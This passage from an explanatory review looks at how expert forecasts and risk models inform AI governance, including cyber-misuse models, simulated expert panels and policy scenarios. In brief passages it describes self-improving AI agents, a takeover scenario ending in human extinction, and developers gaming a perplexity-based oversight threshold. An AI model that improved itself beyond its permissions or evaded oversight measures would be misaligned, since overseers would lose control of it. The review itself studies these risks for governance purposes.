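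Bouchard also criticized the scenarios, suspecting that the slowest one was so ambitious that it led people to expect more progress. In that scenario, AI can do about half of the freelance software jobs that take a person eight hours, and robots can load a dishwasher in some homes. Connacher Murphy, the white paper's lead author, replied that people who expected less could still choose "slow" as the best match, and that some respondents thought AI had already reached that level. To measure any effect of the slowest scenario on expectations, the institute would have to give another group a scenario with almost no progress.

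In Wave 8, the institute asked for the probability that more than half of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The median expert said 80 percent and, assuming it happens, gave 2050 as the median year. This question is clearer because the probability is harder to confuse with a share of votes, but the answers still depend partly on how respondents expect the panel to judge. Someone who expects AGI in 2035 but thinks colleagues will take ten years to accept that it exists should answer 2045.

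### The AI Digest survey of 2025

AI Digest asked people to forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025. The research group Epoch AI analyzed 421 responses, mostly from people who had found the survey through social media or AI Digest's newsletter. The respondents weren't typical of AI researchers. Half expected machines to be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and three-quarters gave more than a 10 percent chance that this would lead to extremely bad outcomes.

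| Measure at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks; human experts = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name computers or technology as the country's most important problem | 2% | About 0.6% |

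AI Digest's readers forecast benchmark scores well, except on Cybench, a hacking test. Some of them had expected AI companies to avoid publishing high Cybench scores because these would attract scrutiny. LEAP's benchmark forecasts look much worse, but this doesn't prove AI Digest's readers are better forecasters, because they were looking only a year ahead and many of them expected rapid progress, which turned out to be right.

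Respondents did worse on revenue. The survey gave them an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, when the companies' annualized revenue was already about $6.4 billion by the end of 2024. Many respondents assumed it would double or triple in a year. Even tripling the correct figure would have given only $19.2 billion, so most of the error came from unexpectedly fast growth.

By contrast, forecasters overestimated public concern about AI. Some expected job losses and safety fears to make it a major public issue within the year, but this didn't happen. Epoch AI suggests that forecasters had less good data to extrapolate from on AI's real-world effects than on benchmarks.

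### Why near-term scores may not settle the long-term argument

The AI Digest respondents who expected machines to surpass people at every task by 2030 were slightly less accurate than those who expected it later, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. The first group had tended to forecast higher benchmark scores. Some results came in above the median forecast and one well below it, which may be why neither group was clearly more accurate.

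People can also make the same benchmark forecasts and disagree about what the scores mean. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil, who expects human-level AI to take decades. An important difference between them is how much they think benchmark scores reveal about progress toward human-level AI. If two such people both forecast 40 percent on FrontierMath, they get the same accuracy score, and the result is no evidence of whose long-term view is right.

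Even the Navier–Stokes result may be less informative than it seems. Many of the optimists on LEAP argued that mathematics suits AI because its answers can be verified. Someone could believe this and still expect slow progress in management or medicine, where it is harder to tell whether an answer is right. This person might have given a solution by 2027 almost the same chance as someone who expects AI to automate most work soon, in which case the result would be little evidence for either view over the other.

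Several successes in the same year probably share a cause, so they add little evidence beyond the first. Short-term accuracy was also almost unrelated to forecasts of long-term risk in the 2022 tournament.

Even if forecasters agreed on the speed of AI progress, its effects would remain uncertain. In Wave 10, in June and July 2026, panelists made forecasts assuming either slow or rapid progress up to 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports that, with rapid progress, the median expert expected advanced economies to grow by 5 percent in 2050, compared with about 2 percent a year recently. In that scenario, the median expert also gave a one-in-ten chance of at least 10 percent growth. Most groups expected life satisfaction to hardly change, however fast AI improved.

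Near-term questions about the link between AI's abilities and its effects would be more useful for testing long-term views. LEAP's median expert expects the number of white-collar jobs in the US to grow by 2 percent between 2025 and the end of 2030, compared with 6.8 percent if the recent trend continued. By itself this forecast is hard to interpret, because a recession could also slow hiring. The institute planned to ask for employment forecasts under slow, moderate and rapid AI progress. It could then compare actual employment with the forecasts for the scenario closest to what happened. This would make it much easier to identify forecasters who were right about AI's abilities but wrong about their effects.

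## How elicited judgments are turned into governance decisions

Even with an accurate forecast of AI's abilities, officials deciding what to do still need some idea of how much harm those abilities could cause, which policies would reduce it, and when to act. Experts can help with all of this, but every step from a judgment to a decision adds new assumptions.

### Risk models for cyberattacks

A risk model splits a possible harm into parts that people can estimate separately. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) recommends a separate model for each scenario, with experts giving three estimates for each quantity. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied this approach to nine kinds of attack by criminals and states. Each model has the same form:

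yearly loss = groups × attempts per group × probability of success × loss per success

One model covers criminal groups of about ten people who steal and lock the data of small and medium-sized companies, then demand a ransom. For a world without useful AI, the team's most likely values were 10 groups, 200 attempts per group each year and a 6.4 percent chance of success. A successful attack costs the victim $650,000 for recovery and, on average, $165,000 in ransom. Multiplying these gives:

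10 × 200 × 0.064 × $815,000 ≈ $104 million a year

The 6.4 percent comes from multiplying the estimated chances of success at nine steps, each between 50 and 90 percent, because failure at any step ends the attack. If AI raised the chance at every step by a tenth (from 60 to 66 percent, for example), the overall chance would more than double, to about 15 percent. An expert who overestimated every step by a tenth would likewise more than double the final estimate.

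These starting values came mostly from public data, which is poor because attackers publish little and victims often keep quiet. The team thought there could be from 1 to 40 such groups. That range alone would put the yearly loss between about $10 million and $417 million.

The team then asked a panel how AI would change the numbers. It approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. They followed the IDEA protocol, making two rounds of estimates with an online discussion in between, run by superforecasters. The experts saw tasks of increasing difficulty from two tests of hacking ability. For each task, they assumed that AI could do it and everything easier, and estimated the effect on each part of the model. With ten parts and five levels of difficulty, each expert had to make about 50 sets of estimates for just one kind of attack.

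To combine the answers, a computer repeatedly picks one expert at random, draws a value from each of that expert's ranges and multiplies those values. Keeping each expert's answers together avoids the misleading results of averaging across experts separately at each step.

The experts' estimates of probabilities varied much less than their estimates of quantities, such as the number of groups or the loss per attack. This may be partly because a probability can't exceed 1. Some experts also seemed overconfident. An expert whose answer is far from the others' should usually give a wider range, but the correlation between that distance and the width of the range was 0.8 for one expert and only 0.08 for another.

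### Two groups, two answers

*Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), an earlier pilot study, shows what can underlie such a spread. It asked experts about only one step, whether a criminal group could develop and deploy working malware. Forecasters in another study had put the chance at 25 percent without AI. The pilot's experts raised it to 30 to 35 percent with the AI of early 2025, and to 40 to 65 percent with AI that could solve the hardest tasks on a hacking test.

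Participants discussed each task in two separate groups. On the fourth of five tasks, the final answers were 55, 60 and 60 percent in one group and 33 and 33 percent in the other. The mean of all five is 48 percent, which isn't close to anyone's answer. The first group thought the harder puzzles resembled real attacks and that many criminals lacked the skills to solve them. The other group thought real attacks were much messier than puzzles and that few criminals could use AI well.

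One member of the first group moved from 40 to 55 percent after a five-minute discussion with colleagues who had said 55 and 60. This person might have moved down if assigned to the other group. The study was also very small. Of 20 people invited, seven answered every question, and the researchers excluded two participants who had misread it.

The two groups disagreed about what a test score means, so more tests of the same kind wouldn't resolve their disagreement. Murray and colleagues recommend controlled trials that compare people with and without AI. The biology trial with beginners supports this advice, since AI scored high on the test but didn't help them finish the laboratory work.

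### What risk models leave out

The code of practice for the EU's AI Act already calls on developers of the most advanced models to use "state of the art" risk modeling. But *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, which draws on a workshop with 22 experts, points out that the code doesn't define the term and that there is no consensus on what it means.

The paper explains why methods from nuclear safety are hard to transfer to AI. Engineers can list most of the ways a reactor's parts might fail, but general-purpose AI works in open-ended settings and can fail in ways nobody has listed. Existing methods can't handle all the variables and their interactions. Adding more of them to a model doesn't solve the problem, because experts then have to supply more numbers, which they already struggle to calibrate. The paper also lists institutional questions, such as who should build, check and update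 the models.

The cyber models have several of these weaknesses. They leave out how defenders would respond to AI, and they assume that criminals can get around AI companies' safeguards. Both choices probably make the risk look too high. But the models also leave out entirely new kinds of attack, which makes the risk look too low, and nobody knows which error is larger. Murray and colleagues advise against using the models' exact numbers for decisions, though they think the models can help defenders set priorities. This modest claim is most convincing for the ransomware model, the only one for which human experts estimated AI's effect.

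### Replacing the panel with language models

For the other eight models, the team had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer as five specialists, including a malware analyst and a network defender. *Scalable Delphi* develops this idea into a full procedure. It is by Tobias Lorenz and Mario Fritz, who also worked on the cyber models. Each simulated panelist is a language model given a description of a professional background, and another model acts as organizer, summarizing the arguments between rounds.

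A human Delphi study with three rounds typically takes three or four months. Researchers can rerun a simulated one whenever the evidence changes, or remove a piece of evidence to see how much it affected the results. That would be very useful for questions about AI, where a panel's assumptions can be out of date before its report appears.

Nobody knows the true chance that a hypothetical attack would succeed, so Lorenz and Fritz tested the simulated panels on questions with known answers. They hid one AI system's score on a hacking test and asked the panels to estimate it from other systems' scores. Across three tests, panels based on two leading models were wrong by 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points on average. Using the other systems' average score as the estimate gave errors of 12 to 20 points.

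These results are good, but the task was fairly easy. When the researchers concealed the names of the systems and the tests, the estimates on two of the three tests tended to be high when the true score was low. Revealing the systems' names produced most of the improvement. The panelists therefore seem to rely largely on knowing which AI systems are strong, which doesn't show that they know how criminals behave. They also answered only once in this experiment, so it didn't test the exchange of arguments that defines a Delphi study. In the cyber project, a second round didn't significantly change the quality of the simulated estimates.

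On one of the tests, the largest error came when the hidden system was better than all the systems the panel had seen. Anyone estimating the risk from future AI also has to judge systems better than any they have seen.

Lorenz and Fritz also compared simulated panels with human ones in three earlier studies, including the pilot on malware and a study of melting ice sheets, and found agreement on most quantities. The ransomware model gives more reason for caution. Murray and colleagues found that simulated experts' probabilities were within 6 percent of the human ones on average, but their estimates of quantities were up to 70 percent lower. When these differences were multiplied together, the human experts' estimate of the increase in risk could be more than ten times as large. A government that consulted only the simulated panel would therefore have seen a much smaller increase in risk,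 though the human experts may be wrong.

In two of the eight simulated models, AI at its 2025 level appeared to reduce the expected loss. The simulated experts argued that AI tools might mislead skilled attackers or slow them down, which is possible. But part of the reduction came from their uncertainty ranges, which were narrower and more symmetrical than those of the starting values. This removed some of the very large losses and lowered the average.

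Lorenz and Fritz traced one disagreement with the human panel to an ambiguous question, then reworded the question, reran it and got consistent estimates. Few organizers could reconvene human experts for this. But being able to rerun questions so easily would also let a researcher keep rewording one until the answer was convenient, so researchers should publish every version they tried.

Agreement among simulated experts is also weaker evidence than it looks, because panelists based on the same language model probably make the same mistakes. Using them would also create a conflict of interest, because a government would be relying on an AI company's product to judge the dangers of such products. For now, simulated panels seem most useful for finding badly worded questions before human experts see them.

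### Comparing policies against scenarios for 2030

A risk model estimates how much harm to expect but doesn't show which law would prevent it. In 2023 the forecasting company Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, held a two-day workshop to compare policies directly. Aldred (2023), in *AI Risk & Policy Forecasts from Metaculus & FLI’s AI Pathways Workshop*, reports that the organizers wrote four scenarios for 2030, which differed in how suddenly AI advanced and how well companies and countries cooperated.

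| Scenario | The world in 2030 |
|---|---|
| The Pause Perdures | Society has chosen to stop at AI not much stronger than GPT-4 |
| Gatekeeper | An international body controls the only superintelligent AI and prevents rivals |
| Accelerando, Diminuendo | Companies compete, people hand over decisions to AI, and the population is falling |
| Crash on Takeoff | A company secretly builds self-improving AI, and humanity is extinct |

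Experts then named developments that would push the world toward each scenario. The organizers ranked these, kept about 20, and looked for US government policies and agreements between companies that might affect these developments. Finally, mixed teams of AI experts, policy experts and professional forecasters gave probabilities with and without particular policies. About 20 people took part, but on average only five or six answered each question.

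The participants were most hopeful about two policies. One would restrict APIs, the connections through which other software uses a language model, so that AI agents couldn't use them to improve themselves. The other, a form of export control, would ban anyone in the United States from openly releasing models above a certain level.

| Policy | Chance of adoption by 2027 | Chance of self-improving AI agents without it | With it |
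|---|---|---|---|
| API restrictions | 7% | 90% | 67% |
| API restrictions and export controls | 5% | 90% | 60% |

These forecasts are more useful to a campaigner than a plain probability of disaster. If API restrictions really cause the 23-point reduction, raising their chance of adoption by 10 percentage points would lower the chance of self-improving agents by 2.3 points.

The numbers also contain a warning that Aldred doesn't mention. If API restrictions have a 7 percent chance and both policies together have a 5 percent chance, then export controls are also in force in five-sevenths of the cases with API restrictions. The 67 percent must therefore be a weighted average:

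(5/7) × 60% + (2/7) × 85% ≈ 67%

API restrictions alone would lower the chance only from 90 to about 85 percent, so most of their apparent benefit comes from cases where export controls are also in force. Medians from such small groups don't have to fit this rule exactly, but an official would want to resolve the question before choosing one policy without the other.

Other answers are hard to reconcile. Participants gave a 51 percent chance that there would be more than ten leading AI developers in 2030, and a 68 percent chance if the government limited the computing power used to train AI. Yet the median estimate for the number of leading developers when AI transforms the world was four, with an upper quartile of seven. The two questions concern different dates, and different people may have answered them.

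The participants thought the US government would probably do little unless something went wrong. They gave a 10 percent chance of limits on computing power by 2025, or 30 percent if a moderate AI disaster happened first. They gave a 15 percent chance that the government would require companies to report large training runs by 2026. President Biden ordered such reporting in October 2023, five months after Aldred's article, although no such disaster had happened. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

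The choice of scenarios may have mattered more than any forecast. In both good futures, somebody has stopped most AI developers from going further, while in both bad ones the developers compete. Participants looking for ways to reach the good futures were therefore likely to favor restrictions. An easy way to test this would have been to add a fifth scenario, written by someone who opposes restrictions, in which companies compete to build very powerful AI and the result is good.

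### Triggers tied to observable events

Officials can also decide in advance what they will do if a certain event happens, which is the main advice in the RAND review by Sarma and colleagues. They compare AI to a conflict over Taiwan, which defense planners prepare for without first agreeing on how likely it is. Governments would write plans for several possible AI futures and choose events that would prompt them to reconsider those plans, such as AI completing software projects that take several weeks.

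The evidence needed depends on the decision. Sarma and colleagues would base safety measures on what AI can do and whether those capabilities change existing dangers, for example by shifting the balance between cyberattackers and defenders. Programs for workers could wait until AI visibly affects jobs. Investment in innovation should continue regardless of beliefs about AI timelines.

They also want organizers to ask conditional questions, as in the study of safeguards against AI-assisted epidemics, because officials can't tell from a 20 percent chance of some event whether they can change it.

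Triggers let people with very different forecasts accept the same plan. Someone who expects AI to stall has little reason to object to a rule that applies only if AI keeps advancing. But a trigger has to be precise. For example, one based on AI completing multiweek projects must state the required success rate, because METR's task-length figures depend heavily on it. Someone needs access to evidence on whether the trigger has been met, which is why the CSET workshop's proposals for company disclosure matter. The plan also has to name who must act. Ratings like those in the large Delphi study don't settle this, because participants held both developers and governments highly responsible for most risks.

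### Why choosing an indicator is hard

Test scores quickly become less useful as indicators. Sarma and colleagues write that AI often reaches the top of leading benchmarks within two years of their release, and that test questions have leaked into training data. Governments could instead set a limit based on perplexity, a standard measure of how well a language model predicts text.

To calculate it, researchers look at the probability p that the model gave to each of the N words that actually came next:

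perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

If a model gives one word a probability of 1/2 and the next a probability of 1/8, its perplexity on those two words is 4, as if it had been choosing among four equally likely words each time. Lower perplexity means better prediction. The measure is attractive because companies can calculate it for any language model on the same text, and it doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of which tasks are important.

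However, a company could game the limit by making its model less confident. If a model gives the correct next word a probability of 0.9 every time, its perplexity is about 1.1. Lowering that probability to 0.6 raises the perplexity to about 1.7, which makes the model look weaker even though its best guess is still the same word.

Perplexity also doesn't measure some important abilities. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for doing tasks well, can make the model much better at writing software or running experiments without making it better at predicting ordinary text. A company could therefore stay within the limit while its models became more dangerous.

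Computing power, the more traditional measure, has a similar weakness. Biden's 2023 executive order set its reporting threshold for most models at 10²⁶ operations in training. As algorithms improve, developers can get the same abilities with less computing power, so a dangerous model could stay below the threshold.

These examples support the advice of Sarma and colleagues to combine several imperfect indicators instead of trusting one. A company would find it harder to manipulate perplexity, task length and outside test results all at once. But the indicators will sometimes disagree, so governments would also need a rule for that. If any one indicator can trigger action, there will be more false alarms, and if all must agree, the response may come too late.

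### The case against a single probability

Most of these methods depend on experts' probabilities. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, argues that a single probability is badly suited to AI catastrophes because it mixes randomness with ignorance. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI will cause one.)

Lohn gives the example of a six-sided die of which you have seen three sides, one with a star and two blank. Judging from those three sides, the probability of rolling a star is 1/3. But you know of only one star among all six sides, so the evidence supports a star only to degree 1/6, which Lohn calls Belief. The Plausibility of a star is 4/6, because every side except the two blank ones has or could have a star. The gap between Belief and Plausibility comes from the three sides you haven't seen.

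For AI, an expert would divide 1 into certainty that a catastrophe will happen (C), certainty that it won't (N) and ignorance (I). Then:

Belief = C, Plausibility = C + I, probability = C / (C + N)

This can reveal differences that don't show in a single probability. An expert who says 25 percent might mean C = 0.25 and N = 0.75, with no ignorance. Another might mean C = 0.001 and N = 0.003, with almost everything unknown. Lohn also shows that the skeptics and the concerned group in the 2023 collaboration could, in theory, have had the same Belief in catastrophe. If C is 0.0005 for both, the gap between the skeptics' 0.1 percent and the concerned group's 25 percent could come entirely from how much evidence each saw against a catastrophe. Nobody asked them, so we don't know whether they meant this. Their written reasons suggest that they also disagreed about the evidence for catastrophe.

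One reply is that probabilities can also express ignorance. If each hidden side of the die has a star with probability q, the chance of rolling a star is (1 + 3q)/6, which runs from 1/6 to 4/6 as q goes from 0 to 1. An expert could report that range, or a distribution over it. Lohn objects, fairly, that a distribution usually imposes more structure than the evidence justifies, but a range doesn't have this problem.

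A more serious difficulty is that Belief and Plausibility can support opposite decisions. Suppose a precaution costs $1 million and would prevent a $4 million loss if the star came up. It is worth buying if the probability of the star is above 25 percent. An official who uses the Belief of 17 percent would therefore reject the precaution, while one who uses the Plausibility of 67 percent would buy it. Officials need some further rule, such as preparing for anything plausible, and their decision will depend largely on which rule they choose.

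Combining experts' Beliefs is no easier than combining their probabilities. Lohn considers two experts, one 15 percent certain of catastrophe and the other 20 percent. Their combined Belief is 32 percent if the rest of each expert's judgment is ignorance, but 3 or 4 percent, depending on the formula, if the rest is certainty that no catastrophe will occur. Lohn acknowledges that the results can be strange. Such answers would also be very hard to test, because an expert who gives a Belief of 0.001 and a Plausibility of 0.997 will never be clearly wrong.

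Lohn recommends continuing to ask experts for probabilities and adding two questions, about how strong the evidence is for the outcome and how strong it is against it. This seems worth doing, since the extra questions take little time and would help officials distinguish an expert who has good reasons to expect safety from one who has no idea what to expect.

### Whether a small panel has the standing to advise

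Governments have long taken advice from small groups of experts, so small size alone doesn't make a panel illegitimate. Its legitimacy depends largely on what it is asked to do. Nine cybersecurity specialists can reasonably estimate how AI would help an attacker, but they have no special right to decide how much privacy or innovation a country should give up to stop that attacker. Sarma and colleagues point out that a government official and a venture capitalist could accept the same forecast and still weigh security against innovation differently. A panel that recommends policies, as the Metaculus workshop came close to doing, makes some of these choices for other people.

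Organizers can at least disclose who the members are and how they chose them. The malware pilot names nine participants and their employers, which included AI institutes, companies and government agencies. Readers can therefore see that one participant also co-wrote the paper and that three later co-wrote the larger cyber study. Lohn and three of the cyber modelers also helped write *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*. Such overlap is hard to avoid in a new field and doesn't prove bias, but it means the papers aren't independent of one another. Aldred's report doesn't name the Metaculus workshop's participants, so readers can't tell how many already agreed with the Future of Life Institute, which had recently published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in leading AI development.

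Organizers should also report how many people declined. In the cyber study, 34 of the 43 experts approached didn't take part. They may just have been busy, but some may have thought the questions had no sensible answers, and a government should hear that opinion.

Funding matters for similar reasons. RAND's review states that gifts and grants helped pay for it and points to a list of donors. It also discloses that language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic wrote most of the first draft, under the direction of human researchers who checked and revised it. Some readers will trust the review less for this, but the disclosure lets them look for bias in those companies' favor.

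Dissent is the easiest of these to disclose and probably the most useful. The malware pilot published every participant's estimates and reasons, without names. An official who saw only the average of 48 percent would not know that participants held two opposing views of what hacking tests measure. Publishing names separately from answers also protects people who might not speak freely if their employers could tell which answers were theirs, although colleagues may guess on a very small panel.

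If disclosure shows that a panel is narrow, organizers could let critics nominate some of the members or have a second group with different sponsors repeat the exercise. Officials should also explain publicly why they followed or rejected the advice, because voters can remove officials but not panelists. None of these remedies works for advice that experts give to companies and officials in private, because outsiders may never learn that there was a panel.
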